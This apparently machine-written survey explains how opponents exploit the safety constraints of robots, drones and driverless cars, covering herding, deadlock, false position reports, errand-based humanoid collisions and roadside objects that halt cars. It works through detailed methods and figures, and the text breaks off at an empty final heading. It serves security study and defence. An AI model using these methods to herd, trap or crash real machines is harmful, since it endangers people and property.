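# When adversaries exploit an autonomous system's own safety constraints

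## How safety rules work and what an opponent gains by knowing them

Autonomous cars, ships, aircraft, satellites and mobile robots all follow rules meant to keep them from doing harm. For example, a delivery robot keeps a set distance from people, and a driverless car stops when its software cannot interpret the road ahead. Engineers call such a rule a safety constraint, a condition that the system may not break whatever its task. Most safety constraints refer to things outside the system, such as a pedestrian's position or another ship's heading. Anyone who can change those things can therefore change what the system does, and an opponent who knows the rule can do so on purpose.

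A mild case occurred in a shopping complex in Osaka, where researchers ran patrols with Robovie 2, a remotely operated robot. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, the robot asked anyone in its path to step aside and moved off in the opposite direction if the person stayed put. Most adults stepped aside, but children often did not. Futurism's *How an Abused Robot was Trained to Run from Children* describes them linking hands in a ring so that the robot could not get through. Turning back works well for avoiding collisions, but it also let anyone who stood in front of the robot decide where it went. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015) describes the researchers' remedy, which was to predict where abuse was likely and have the robot leave before it began. This made abuse less common in a real mall, although the robot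 still had to give up the corridor when it left early.

### Safety and progress

Computer scientists have long distinguished safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the distinction to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on program correctness. For a machine with a job to do, liveness amounts to progress, such as delivering a parcel or getting a passenger to the airport.

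Engineers can guarantee a robot's safety but usually not its progress. For example, a robot that never leaves its charging station is safe but makes no progress. To stay safe, a robot needs at least one harmless action at every moment, and backing away or standing still will often do. To make progress, it needs other people to leave it a way through. When the two requirements conflict, safety takes priority because it is a constraint, not a preference. An opponent who can create this conflict at will therefore has close to a veto over the task, without ever making the robot unsafe.

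*Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs, 2023) describes a monitor that checks the main controller's commands and intervenes only when safety requires it. Engineers have good reasons for building systems this way. The main controller may be too complicated to verify fully, but the monitor is small enough to analyse, and a designer can build it without knowing anything about the mission. However, a monitor with no information about the mission has no basis for treating a one-hour delay as worse than a one-second delay, and it responds to a staged obstacle exactly as it would to a genuine one.

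### Zones, distances and fallbacks

A keep-out zone is a region around an object or place that the system may not enter. The region can also be abstract, such as a cone of directions. In the inspection mission that Dunlap and colleagues model, several small spacecraft examine a larger one, and none may point its sensor within 30 degrees of the Sun. Collision avoidance works like a keep-out zone that travels with another object. Each craft in the model has a collision radius of 5 metres, so the centres of any two must stay at least 10 metres apart. The model also limits speed to 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for every metre of distance from the larger craft, so the limit falls as a craft approaches.

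A minimum distance is not enough to keep craft apart, because a moving craft needs room to stop. The modelled craft weighs 12 kg and its thrusters deliver 1 newton along each axis, so it needs about 6 metres to stop from 1 m/s. A craft approaching its neighbour at that speed from 11 metres away still obeys the 10-metre rule but can no longer avoid breaking it. Dunlap and colleagues therefore also limit a craft's approach speed, so that it can always stop before it reaches the minimum distance. This is the right choice for safety, but it makes the rule take effect farther out, so an opponent can trigger it from farther away.

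A fallback is what the system does when it cannot continue safely. Usually it stops, holds position or returns to base. In a warehouse with automated vehicles, one simple response to a fault is to stop every vehicle. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (2026) instead proposes a "dead zone" around the fault, with affected vehicles travelling along its edge in a single direction, without waiting, until they are clear. The paper proves that no collisions occur for dead zones up to a certain perimeter, provided that the planner met certain conditions when it drew up the original routes. The paper covers faults, not attacks, but the choice of fallback also determines whether someone who can cause or fake a fault can shut down one aisle or the whole warehouse.

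### The safety filter

Many recent robots enforce their constraints with a safety filter, a piece of software between the planner and the motors. In every control cycle the planner proposes an action, for instance a velocity. If the action keeps the safety constraints, the filter passes it on unchanged. If not, the filter replaces it with the closest action that does. Written as an optimisation, the filter solves

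minimise ‖u − u_plan‖² over the available actions u,

subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Here u_plan is the planned action and h is the control barrier function, a formula that scores how far the system is from danger. The score is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative beyond it. The constant α, in units of "per second", sets how fast the score may fall. Far from danger, h is large, so the right-hand side is strongly negative and the condition barely restricts the planner. Close to the edge, h is small and may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. A system that obeys the condition at every moment has a score of at least h(0)e^(−αt) after t seconds, which never reaches zero.

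Ames and colleagues give the general result, replacing αh with a strictly increasing function of h. Any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the condition keeps the system in the safe set. If noise or a modelling error pushes the system out, the same condition drives it back. They also show that, for bounded safe sets and under mild assumptions, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Engineers therefore prefer it to earlier versions, which required that h never decrease anywhere and so interfered with the planner far more than is needed for safety.

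Minimal interference makes a safety filter predictable, which is a problem only when someone might exploit it. The filter always picks the acceptable action closest to the planned one, so the planned action and the surroundings determine its correction. If the same person repeats the same approach and the planned action is unchanged, the system retreats in the same way every time.

### A robot that must keep two metres away

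Suppose a robot must stay at least d = 2 m from an intruder. Let r be the current distance between them, let h = r² − d², and set α to 1 per second. The robot can measure the intruder's velocity, and it controls its own velocity directly, so inertia plays no part. If the intruder closes in at speed w and the robot moves away at speed u, the gap changes at the rate u − w, and h changes at the rate 2r(u − w). Putting this into the filter's condition and rearranging gives

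u ≥ w − α(r² − d²)/(2r).

The table shows what this requires at several distances, for an intruder walking towards the robot at 1 m/s and for one standing still in its path.

| Gap r | Intruder closes at 1 m/s: slowest acceptable retreat | Intruder stands still: fastest acceptable approach |
|---|---|---|
| 4.00 m | none; the robot may still approach at 0.50 m/s | 1.50 m/s |
| 3.24 m | 0 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
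| 3.00 m | 0.17 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| 2.50 m | 0.55 m/s | 0.45 m/s |
| 2.21 m | 0.80 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 2.00 m | 1.00 m/s | 0 m/s |

In the first case, the intruder approaches a robot that plans to stay where it is. The robot stays still until the gap shrinks to 3.24 m, then begins to back away, slowly at first. Five seconds later the gap is 2.01 m and the robot is retreating at 0.99 m/s, almost as fast as the intruder is approaching. In open space the smallest acceptable correction points directly away from the intruder, so the intruder controls the robot's direction as well as its speed. Making a system move where an opponent wants by triggering its avoidance behaviour is called herding.

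Adjusting α changes the distance at which the retreat begins, from 2.56 m with α = 2 to 4.83 m with α = 0.5, but in both cases the robot ends up moving at the intruder's speed. A robot that cannot measure velocity is worse off, because if its filter has to assume that anyone might be approaching at 1 m/s, it will back away from a person standing still 3 m away.

Robots can do the herding too. In *Noncooperative Herding With Control Barrier Functions*, Grover, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) programmed "dog" robots to keep "sheep" agents out of a protected zone. The dogs could influence the sheep only through the sheep's tendency to move away from them. The dogs' controller scores each sheep with a formula of the same form as the one above, the squared distance from the zone's centre minus the zone's squared radius. It then calculates how the dogs must move so that the sheep's own avoidance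 keeps that score from falling below zero. For one dog and one sheep, the paper proves that suitable velocities always exist, under stated bounds on the distances involved and with no limit on the dog's speed. Two dogs had high success rates against up to ten sheep in simulation, and one real dog robot kept two sheep robots out of several zones. The purpose was protective, but the same mathematics applies to hostile herding. The sheep follow a simple repulsion law rather than a safety filter, so the result extends to filtered robots only by analogy, though the arithmetic above suggests that the analogy is a good one.

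If the robot's planned speed is 1 m/s and the intruder stands still on the straight line between the robot and its goal, the robot starts to brake 3.24 m from the intruder and creeps towards a standstill at 2 m. This is paralysis, which means making a system stop or wait indefinitely by triggering its caution. A robot that can move only along the line stays stuck, but one that can move in a plane might get around the intruder.

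*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works out when a safety filter can create unwanted resting points, where the correction exactly cancels the planned action. These points always lie on the edge of the safe region. For a robot that steers straight at its goal past one round obstacle, the resting point is a saddle: the robot stays there only if it is perfectly aligned with the obstacle and the goal, and any sideways offset grows. The offset may grow slowly, though. Suppose an intruder holds a robot 2 m away, and the robot has a distant goal and a planned speed of 1 m/s. If the robot starts one centimetre off the line, it takes about twelve seconds to slide round to the intruder's side, which gives the intruder plenty of time to move back into line.

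Other shapes trap the robot without any such effort. Mestres and colleagues give an example of an obstacle with a dent in it, where the resting point inside the dent is stable, so small disturbances die out. Two people standing two metres apart create such a dent between their circles, and a robot heading for the space between them comes to rest two metres from each. Retuning the filter does not help, because they prove that the resting points do not depend on the choice of h or α. The choice of planner matters more, since in many cases it determines whether a resting point is stable, but they also construct a system that has a stable resting point under every linear planner that would otherwise reach the goal. An earlier paper, *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020), had found stable resting points in a related design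 even for simple systems, and proposed a modification that avoids those on the boundary. This work describes robots that get stuck on ordinary obstacles and does not consider an opponent, though an opponent could presumably arrange such obstacles.

The robot has stayed safe so far, but it won't if its top speed is 0.8 m/s and an intruder keeps coming at 1 m/s. The condition requires the robot to retreat at 0.8 m/s when the gap is 2.21 m and faster when the gap is smaller, so below 2.21 m the optimisation has no solution. Even if the robot retreats as fast as it can, the gap closes at 0.2 m/s. It drops below the two-metre limit about one second later, and the intruder can touch the robot ten seconds after that. A wall behind the robot causes the same failure at any top speed.

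Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, state the general condition that a safe action exists only if the robot can physically escape at least as fast as the filter requires, after accounting for its existing motion. Constraints that the robot could satisfy one at a time may also be impossible to satisfy together. When no solution exists, some filters relax the constraint, which keeps the software running but allows a violation. The safety guarantee has therefore always depended on assumptions about what the surroundings can do, and guarantees against a worst-case opponent are an attempt to state those assumptions explicitly.

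### Three ways in and three things to gain

An opponent can reach a safety constraint through real objects or movement, through false signals, or through legitimate requests.

Using real objects and movement against a machine takes no technical skill, as Robovie's patrols demonstrated, but it puts the opponent or the opponent's property within the machine's reach. The robot with a top speed of 0.8 m/s shows why it is risky to rely on the machine to behave safely. Carscoops' *PSA* (2026) warned readers not to play chicken with a Tesla Cybercab by jumping in front of it.

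A false-signal attack triggers the safety response with fabricated data. The filter in the worked example uses measured values of r and w, so a fabricated reading of 2.5 m and 1 m/s makes the system retreat at 0.55 m/s even though nobody is there. *Learning-based Intelligent Attack against Mobile Robots with Obstacle-avoidance* (Li, He and colleagues, 2019) mentions earlier work in which false satellite-navigation signals misled receivers and sound disturbed drones' gyroscopes until the drones crashed. The opponent can stay at a distance and risks no collision, but needs some way to interfere with the sensors or messages the system relies on.

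An attacker's least obvious route is to make legitimate requests. Bao and colleagues studied humanoid robots that accept errands from several users. In their example, a hospital bedside assistant is delivering medication when a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water as well. The robot can complete each errand separately, but the detour may leave its limbs in a position or motion from which continuing the delivery leads to a collision that its safety filter cannot prevent. The team found such combinations for all seven types of filter they tried in simulation, and made a real Unitree G1 humanoid collide. They expect such attacks to be hard to detect or attribute because every sensor reading was true and every command was valid.

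An opponent can still gain in three ways when the safety guarantee holds. Besides the herding and paralysis already described, it can make the system waste resources. The system stays safe and may even finish its task, but it spends fuel, battery charge or time on responses that the opponent provoked. The spacecraft model of Dunlap and colleagues shows why a filter offers little protection against this. Each craft has a fuel limit, expressed as 20 m/s of total velocity change. The model treats this limit separately, outside the set that the filter protects, because limiting fuel use would stop the filter from enforcing the other constraints. Stopping from 1 m/s and getting back up to speed uses 2 m/s, so, ignoring orbital drift, ten forced interruptions would use all the fuel allowed, even though each manoeuvre was correct.

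The humanoid collisions and the slow robot with a persistent pursuer fall outside these three results. In those cases the opponent defeats safety itself, which is more serious but tends to require more of the opponent, such as greater speed than the target or detailed knowledge of its filter.

### What the opponent has to know

An opponent can herd the robot crudely knowing only that it backs away. They can walk towards it and correct course along the way, without knowing d or α. Predicting where the robot will stop, or when no action will satisfy its filter, requires more knowledge. The attacker in Bao and colleagues' study knows the filter and its settings, the position of the obstacles, and the start and end of the task under attack. They consider this realistic for a robot on general sale, since an attacker could buy an identical one and reverse-engineer its software.

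Often, though, an opponent can learn the rule just by watching. In the worked example, an observer who knows the form of the rule only has to find d and α. Suppose the intruder walks in at 1 m/s and sees the gap shrinking at 0.83 m/s when it is 3 m wide and at 0.45 m/s when it is 2.5 m wide. Those two readings give two equations, whose solution is α = 1 and d = 2, so the intruder can work out the rule from a single approach.

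Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, prove a stronger result for a related problem. They show that an observer who knows the type of constraint needs only one observation to locate an obstacle that only the other robot can detect. The direction of the filter's correction gives the obstacle's bearing, and the fact that the constraint is exactly met gives its distance. Their robots are teammates, such as two machines carrying furniture together, and the method requires the planned action as well as the corrected one. A stranger would have to guess the plan, which is not hard to do when the robot is moving down a corridor. Li and colleagues go further and have an attacker pose as an obstacle to learn a robot's detection area and goal by trial and observation.

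An observer cannot always work out a robot's parameters by watching it. *Parameter Identification for Multirobot Systems Using Optimization-based Controllers* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2020) examines when an adversarial observer can recover the parameters of a robot team's task from the robots' positions alone. The robots' motion has to be varied enough. In simulations, both estimation methods tested converged on the true values when the motion met this condition and failed when it did not. Nguyen and colleagues' result has a similar condition, since the constraint must be in force at the moment of observation. A robot crossing an empty hall reveals nothing about its two-metre rule. But an opponent who is free to walk up to the robot can trigger the rule at will, from as many distances as the estimate requires.

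## Laboratory robots pushed into traps and deadlocks

The intruder in the worked example could push a robot along but had little control over where it ended up. To bring a robot to a chosen spot, an attacker has to predict how it will react to each approach. Li and colleagues showed in simulation that an attacker can learn this by watching from outside. Their attacker is a robot that starts out knowing nothing about the victim's software or destination and never sends it any data. It gets in the victim's way, as an ordinary obstacle would, and records how the victim responds. It aims to bring the victim to a "trap", such as a pothole, a cage or an area without radio reception.

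### Learning a robot's reactions from outside

The method works because a robot with nothing in its way usually drives straight to its goal, so any turn is probably a reaction to something. By approaching from the front and then from each side, the attacker learns how far away and how far to the side the victim notices obstacles. After each encounter the victim heads straight for its goal again, and three of these straight stretches are enough for a fair estimate of where the goal is.

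The attacker then moves to various positions near the victim and records how the victim moves and turns in response. It uses a standard regression method to build a model of the victim's avoidance behaviour from these records. The model usually cannot be solved directly for the position that would produce a desired movement, so at each step the attacker tests many positions in the model and chooses the one that should bring the victim closest to the trap.

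Li and colleagues also simulated a cruder attacker that kept moving to where it expected the victim to go next. It pushed the victim to one side for a while but could not keep doing so, partly because its prediction errors accumulated. This method may therefore be enough to clear a robot out of a corridor but not to drive it into a cage.

Even the more careful attack has limits. The attacker must stay on one side of the victim's path, with the trap on the other. A car-like victim cannot move sideways, and for some trap positions the attacker eventually can't stay on the correct side. The victim's tendency to head for its goal then outweighs its tendency to avoid the attacker. (The theorem as printed states this condition backwards, but its proof makes the meaning clear.) A victim that can move in any direction has no such protected positions, but it can change course abruptly, so the attacker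 has to be much more agile.

For traps well off to the side of the route, Li and colleagues prove that the victim's path is at most about 0.93r longer than a straight line to the trap, where r is the largest turning radius the victim uses when it reacts. In one simulated run, a car-like robot under attack travelled 5.52 m to the trap in 89 steps. Reaching a more distant trap took 296 steps and 18.35 m.

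A second version of the attack keeps the attacker still as much as possible, because an obstacle constantly moving alongside the victim might set off an alarm or make the victim switch controllers. With the trap in the same place as in the 89-step run, this version took 169 steps and 6.56 m. The comparison is rough because the paper's text and captions disagree about which type of robot made the second run. These figures all come from individual runs, so they do not give a success rate.

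The simulations also favour the attacker. It is faster than the victim and observes it without error, and the victim cannot recognise an attack. An expanded version of the study, *Intelligent Physical Attack Against Mobile Robots With Obstacle-Avoidance* (Li, He and colleagues, 2019), allows for random measurement errors and adds experiments with real robots. It concentrates on robots that react to an obstacle's current position and motion. Li and colleagues expect the attack to work on robots that predict where a moving obstacle will go, too, but with more computation, because the attacker would have to take its own past movements into account.

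### False positions in a group of robots

An attacker who can falsify position reports can disrupt a group of robots without being fast or even nearby. Robots that share a space often broadcast their positions and velocities, and each robot uses the others' broadcasts to choose a collision-free course. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* (Yeke, Pant and colleagues, 2025) presents Raven, a program that searches for false reports that would disrupt such a group. Raven falsifies one robot's reported position to affect another robot, the victim, whose own sensors work normally. The false report might come from a malicious member of the group or from the kind of false signal that also misleads aircraft.

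Yeke and colleagues tested two collision-avoidance algorithms. In ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), each robot calculates a safe velocity, assuming its neighbours will do their share to avoid a collision. GLAS (global-to-local autonomy synthesis) is a learned method and tends to change velocity more smoothly. Raven first simulates the mission without interference. It then repeats the simulation with different false positions at different times, using an optimiser to work towards the attacker's goal. Each false position must be one the robot could have reached at its top speed, and the error must be small enough to pass for ordinary satellite-navigation noise.

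The table shows results for five attack goals, with ten runs for each goal and algorithm. Raven could use five false reports per run. Yeke and colleagues then looked for the smallest number that still worked.

| Attack goal | ORCA: attacks found | ORCA: fewest false reports | GLAS: attacks found | GLAS: fewest false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herding into a chosen area | 10 of 10 | 1 | 9 of 10 | 3 |
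| Deadlock | 10 of 10 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 3 |
| Delay | 10 of 10 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 3 |
| Collision with another robot | 10 of 10 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| Collision with an obstacle | 10 of 10 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 1 |

None of these things happened in the runs without an attack. A single well-chosen false report did more than ten random ones subject to the same limits. Random reports never caused herding, deadlock or delay, even when there were ten of them, but they caused collisions in 10% of runs with five reports and 20% of runs with ten.

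The success rates of 90 to 100% describe how often Raven found a working attack in simulation, which is easier than carrying one out. Raven works from the robots' algorithm, starting positions and destinations, and it can choose the most promising pair of robots. When Yeke and colleagues tried all six pairings in a group of three, attacks succeeded for four.

Small errors in timing or position can also make the attacks fail. One deadlock attack worked in three of five trials when its single false report came up to two seconds early or late. A delay attack also worked in three of five trials when the false position was off by up to a metre. The test for deadlock was lenient, since a robot counted as deadlocked if it moved less than 10 cm in five seconds. In one simulation, however, the victim remained stuck permanently.

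The physical test used three Crazyflies, which are palm-sized quadcopters, in an indoor area six metres square. Motion-capture cameras supplied their positions. Without interference, the drones passed an obstacle on its right, but false reports from within the group made the victim take the longer way round. The test confirms that the attack can work on real aircraft, at least when an insider sends the false reports. For safety reasons, the team did not interfere with satellite signals.

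The false data was hard to detect because it looked much like ordinary noise. During a simulated attack with 20 false satellite readings, two standard anomaly detectors raised no alarm at their normal settings. At a more sensitive setting, the better of the two caught 89% of the false readings but also flagged 19% of the genuine ones. A drone that went into its fallback at every such alarm would get hardly any work done, so this defence could cause the paralysis it was meant to prevent.

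### Five design flaws

Yeke and colleagues trace the attacks to five flaws and propose a countermeasure for each, without testing them.

| Flaw | Consequence | Proposed countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA reacts strongly to each message | One false report can change the victim's course | Smooth incoming data over time |
| The algorithms assume that messages are accurate | A false position has the same effect as a true one | Authenticate messages and cross-check positions |
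| Robots plan only a short way ahead | A small turn can commit the victim to a long detour | Plan further ahead but keep updating the plan often |
| GLAS appears to have had too little variety in its training | Robots collided when their radius was changed from 0.15 to 0.5 | Train on more varied data, including attacks |
| ORCA guarantees safety only when a collision-free velocity exists | Otherwise it takes the safest velocity available, which may still end in a collision or a standstill | Use priority rules in such cases, or more cautious settings |

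Smoothing would weaken the effect of a single false report, but it would slow the response to a real robot that appears suddenly. Authentication prevents outsiders from posing as members of the group, but it does not help against a malicious member, or against an honest robot that has been misled about its own position and passes the error on in a properly signed message.

Cameras could verify a robot's reported position, but Yeke and colleagues assume that the robots have none. To support this assumption, they cite 32,190 flight logs from users of PX4, an open-source autopilot. Only 0.8% of the logs showed a vision sensor in use. Larger or more expensive robots may well be better equipped.

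Deadlock can occur without false data. The team also tested an avoidance algorithm from ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, on a single simulated drone surrounded by obstacles and keep-out zones. The drone stayed trapped for more than ten seconds even though its sensors were working correctly. This resembles the earlier case of the dented obstacle.

### Errands that leave a humanoid badly placed

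A visitor asking the hospital robot for a glass of water is an example of what Bao and colleagues call "goal insertion". Their program SIREN searches for errands that keep a robot from completing its original task. An errand counts only if the robot would have completed that task without it, which excludes tasks that were impossible from the start.

The attack exploits a setting that is hard to get right. Like the spacecraft described earlier, a moving arm needs room to stop, so the filter takes its speed into account. In a simple case, once the filter takes effect it requires

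v + ka ≥ η.

Here v is the arm's velocity away from the obstacle (negative if it is approaching), a is its acceleration away from the obstacle, k is a time constant and η is the "escape rate" the engineers chose. An arm can satisfy this condition while approaching the obstacle if it is slowing down fast enough, so it may hit the obstacle without ever violating the filter.

Suppose an arm is 30 cm from an obstacle and approaching at 1 m/s when the filter takes effect, perhaps because a different part of the arm has just become the closest. Let k be 0.5 seconds, and suppose the arm can decelerate at no more than 2.7 m/s². If the filter makes only the smallest correction needed, the result depends on η as follows.

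| Escape rate η | Deceleration needed at the start | Distance covered before the arm turns back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 2.2 m/s² | 38 cm | The arm hits the obstacle |
| 0.3 m/s | 2.6 m/s² | 28 cm | The arm stops 2 cm short |
| 0.5 m/s | 3.0 m/s² | 23 cm, if the arm could do it | The filter has no solution |

Only escape rates between about 0.25 and 0.35 m/s work in this example. A different speed or distance would shift that range, so an attacker who can influence the arm's position and speed may be able to find a situation where the chosen rate does not work.

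Bao and colleagues observed the same pattern in a simulated humanoid that had to move its right arm past an obstacle in front of its chest. An extra target to the right of the obstacle made the arm approach too fast for the filter to turn it in time. Raising the escape rate stopped the attack at first, but at higher values it succeeded again. The point on the arm closest to the obstacle had switched between the wrist and the elbow, and the robot could no longer move that point away as quickly as the filter required.

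In the first experiment, which found attacks on all seven filters, the researchers chose both the robot's task and the obstacle's position. An attacker in a hospital could control the obstacle's position only by moving furniture. The original tasks may also have left little clearance. According to the results table, the undisturbed robot cleared the obstacle by 0.02 to 0.27 cm, or less than 3 mm, if the unit is correct.

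For the tests on the Unitree G1, the team randomly picked one attack for each filter from those involving only the upper body and a stationary obstacle. All seven failures seen in simulation also occurred on the real robot, which is good evidence that the attacks are not just a product of the simulator. This evidence does not cover walking robots or moving obstacles. The team left those out because they were hard to reproduce accurately and a collision could have damaged an expensive machine.

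A second experiment compared SIREN with random search. The abstract reports three times as many attacks for SIREN, but the results table lists 3,277 against 1,760, or 1.86 times as many, which is also the ratio in the body of the paper. The number of scenarios also differs, with 35 in the text and 40 in the table. The table's percentages fit 40 scenarios with 125 trials each, since 3,277 and 1,760 are 65.5% and 35.2% of 5,000.

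Random search's success matters more than the exact ratio. It found at least one attack in every scenario within 125 trials, so an attacker with a good simulation would hardly need SIREN. But the researchers chose these scenarios because they already knew an attack existed in each. They say they cannot estimate how often an arbitrary task and environment would be vulnerable, and without that figure it is hard to judge how serious the problem is in practice.

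The simplest defence they suggest is to refuse new errands that would interrupt a scheduled task. This would make the attack much harder to time, but a hospital robot could no longer break off for something urgent. An emergency stop is of limited use because a humanoid that stops abruptly may fall over. A more thorough solution would be a filter that predicts the robot's future states and keeps it out of those it cannot recover from. Bao and colleagues regard this as an open research problem for humanoids.

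### What the laboratory leaves out

None of these experiments includes a person who notices that something is wrong. In a warehouse, someone might see that one machine keeps following another, or a supervisor might take over a drone that has flown off its route. Li and colleagues' second strategy allows for an alarm, but their simulated victim has none. Human supervision would probably make slow attacks such as herding and deadlock less effective, but it would help less against a collision that takes a second or two.

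Perception is also much simpler than in normal use. Motion-capture cameras supplied the Crazyflies with their positions, and the study of humanoids did not consider errors in locating the robot or the obstacles around it. A slight error in the robot's estimate of its position might defeat an attack that depends on centimetres, but poor perception also makes a robot less likely to recognise that an obstacle is behaving strangely.

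The attackers in the Raven and SIREN studies know the victim's software in advance, whereas the attacker in the first study has to learn how the victim behaves. None of the studies combined the two approaches, although Bao and colleagues suggest that probing a robot might reveal enough about an unknown filter to attack it. The tests also used research software. Yeke and colleagues did not have access to commercial collision-avoidance algorithms, and manufacturers had not yet included the humanoid filters in their default settings. The results are therefore stronger evidence of risk in designs that companies might adopt than in products already in use.

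### Herding an intruder away

Defenders can use the same behaviour to protect a place. Grover and colleagues' dog robots, for example, kept sheep robots out of a zone. Li and colleagues mention earlier work in which a group of robots herded a hostile aircraft away from critical infrastructure. Herding is attractive for this purpose because defenders don't have to shoot the intruder down, and it may remain intact.

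Whether it works depends on how much the intruder wants to avoid a collision. One of the avoidance methods in the 2019 simulations makes a robot move away from an obstacle at a speed of

k(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)/ρ²,

where ρ is the distance to the obstacle, ρ₀ is the distance at which the robot begins to react and k is the strength of the reaction. This k is unrelated to the time constant in the humanoid example. Suppose an intruder flies towards its target at 1 m/s and reacts to anything within 4 m, and a defender hovers directly in its path. With k = 16 (in metres and seconds), the intruder comes to a halt 2 m from the defender. It is risk-averse, and a defender can steer it by choosing where to hover.

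If the reaction is a hundred times weaker, so that k = 0.16, the two forces balance only when the centres of the aircraft are 0.52 m apart. Aircraft with a radius of 30 cm touch at 0.60 m, so the intruder hits the defender while still moving at almost 0.4 m/s. With k = 0 it does not slow down. Herding cannot stop such a risk-taking intruder, because there is no avoidance behaviour to exploit. The defender has to block it physically, intercept it or protect the target in some other way. Every sheep in the dog-robot experiments was programmed to keep away from the dogs, so the dogs' success is not evidence that herding would work against intruders of this kind.

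A risk-taking intruder may herd the defenders. If a safety filter keeps the defenders 2 m from other aircraft, an intruder that flies straight at them will drive them back, as in the worked example. The defenders could relax this constraint, but then they would have to accept collisions, which could harm people below.

The defenders may not know which kind of intruder they face. They can find out by approaching it and watching whether it turns, much as the attacking robot learned about its victim. But in the example above, the intruder does not react until it is 4 m away, and at 1 m/s it covers that distance in four seconds. A defence that relies on herding therefore needs a second line close enough to the target to act in the remaining time.

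## Driverless cars stopped by harmless roadside objects

The attackers in the laboratory studies had to follow their victim, send it false data or give it errands, but some driving software can be stopped by harmless objects beside the road. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) showed that two cardboard boxes beside an empty lane could stop a simulated driverless car indefinitely. The car detected the boxes correctly, but the part of its software that chooses between driving on, changing lanes and stopping made the wrong choice.

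Wan and colleagues call this kind of fault a semantic denial-of-service vulnerability. A denial-of-service attack makes a service unavailable, often by overloading or crashing it. In the semantic kind, the program runs normally but chooses an action so cautious that the car finishes its journey very late or not at all. The definition covers needless stops and abandoned manoeuvres, such as a lane change that the route requires. Attackers can use only ordinary things such as boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians and other cars, and they have no access to the targeted car's sensors or software.

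The team expected such faults to be common because developers have a strong reason to prefer caution. A single fatal crash can ruin a company's reputation or put it out of business. Robotaxis in commercial service had already stopped for traffic cones that were not in their way.

### Telling excessive caution from justified caution

A testing program can easily recognise a collision. Recognising a needless stop is harder, because a car that stops for a box in the middle of its lane is behaving properly. Wan and colleagues therefore wrote "planning invariants". Each one names a driving situation, the conditions that every added object must meet, and the behaviour that should continue if they all do. For a car following its lane, the invariant amounts to this:

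if every added object is harmless, the car does not stop.

The conditions define "harmless" exactly. A stationary object must lie entirely outside the lanes the car plans to use. A walking pedestrian must stay out of those lanes and not be heading towards them. Another vehicle must either keep to a different lane or follow at a safe distance, no faster than the car. The team derived these conditions from common driving norms and applied them to eight situations, including junctions, lane changes and parking.

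The conditions are easier to defend for boxes than for people. Someone standing beside a crossing counts as harmless, but a careful human driver might well wait to see whether that person steps into the road.

### How the search works

PlanFuzz, the team's testing program, starts from simulated drives in which the planner behaved normally. It adds objects at random and moves any that break the conditions, so a box that lands in the lane ends up beside it. If the car then stops, the planner has violated the invariant. PlanFuzz gives the planner each object's true position and size, which rules out perception errors. Raven, by contrast, needed false positions to trap its drones.

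Random placement is slow because the planner's output usually stays the same until it switches to "stop". PlanFuzz uses the planner's code to detect progress before that switch. Testers mark the lines that order a stop, and PlanFuzz measures how close each numerical comparison came to triggering one. For example, if the car needs 2.11 m of space and two boxes leave 2.30 m, moving a box to leave only 2.20 m counts as progress, even though the car still drives on. PlanFuzz keeps the most promising arrangements, varies them and tries again.

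Starting from drives already known to lead to each fault, PlanFuzz found the fault in 46 seconds on average. It took 208 seconds without the measurements from the code and 165 seconds without the step that keeps objects harmless. A general-purpose testing tool with neither feature found nothing in 24 hours. PlanFuzz needs the planner's source code, which its intended users, the developers, have. Outsiders can use it only if they can obtain the code.

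### Nine faults in three planners

Wan and colleagues tested two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo (versions 3.0 and 5.0) and Autoware (one version). They found nine previously unknown faults. The seven in Apollo affected both tested versions and were still present in version 6.0, the latest at the time.

| Situation | Software | Harmless object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
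| Changing lanes | Apollo | Car following behind | No lane change; the car may never arrive |
| Using the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction | Apollo | Vehicle or object just beyond the obstruction | Permanent stop |
| Using the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction | Apollo | Box off the road | Permanent stop |
| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | Pedestrian standing nearby | Permanent stop |
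| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | Pedestrian leaving the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Junction with stop signs | Apollo | Bicycles parked off the road | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |

The team counts nine faults. Eight can keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently, and the ninth causes an emergency stop. One of the seven involves a pedestrian leaving the junction, who has to keep moving and will eventually be gone, so six is a safer count of permanent stops.

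The team checked every fault by hand and reported no false positives, meaning that each one did violate an invariant. The result therefore relies on the invariants being sound. The search can also miss faults, particularly those that depend on a road layout absent from the original drives.

At a stop sign, Apollo lists the vehicles and bicycles that reached the junction first and waits for them to leave. It decides whether something is waiting in a lane using a threshold of 5 m, which is more than the width of a motorway lane. A bicycle parked off the road can therefore end up on the list, leaving the car waiting indefinitely for it to move.

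The lane-change fault also comes from a generous threshold. Apollo treats the next lane as occupied if a nearby vehicle comes within 2.5 m of that lane's centre. Where lanes are 3.5 m wide, a 2.11 m wide car driving in the middle of its lane is already within that limit, since its side is 2.45 m from the centre of the next lane. A driver following closely can therefore keep the car in front from changing lanes without moving towards the next lane.

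### What the team tested on a real vehicle

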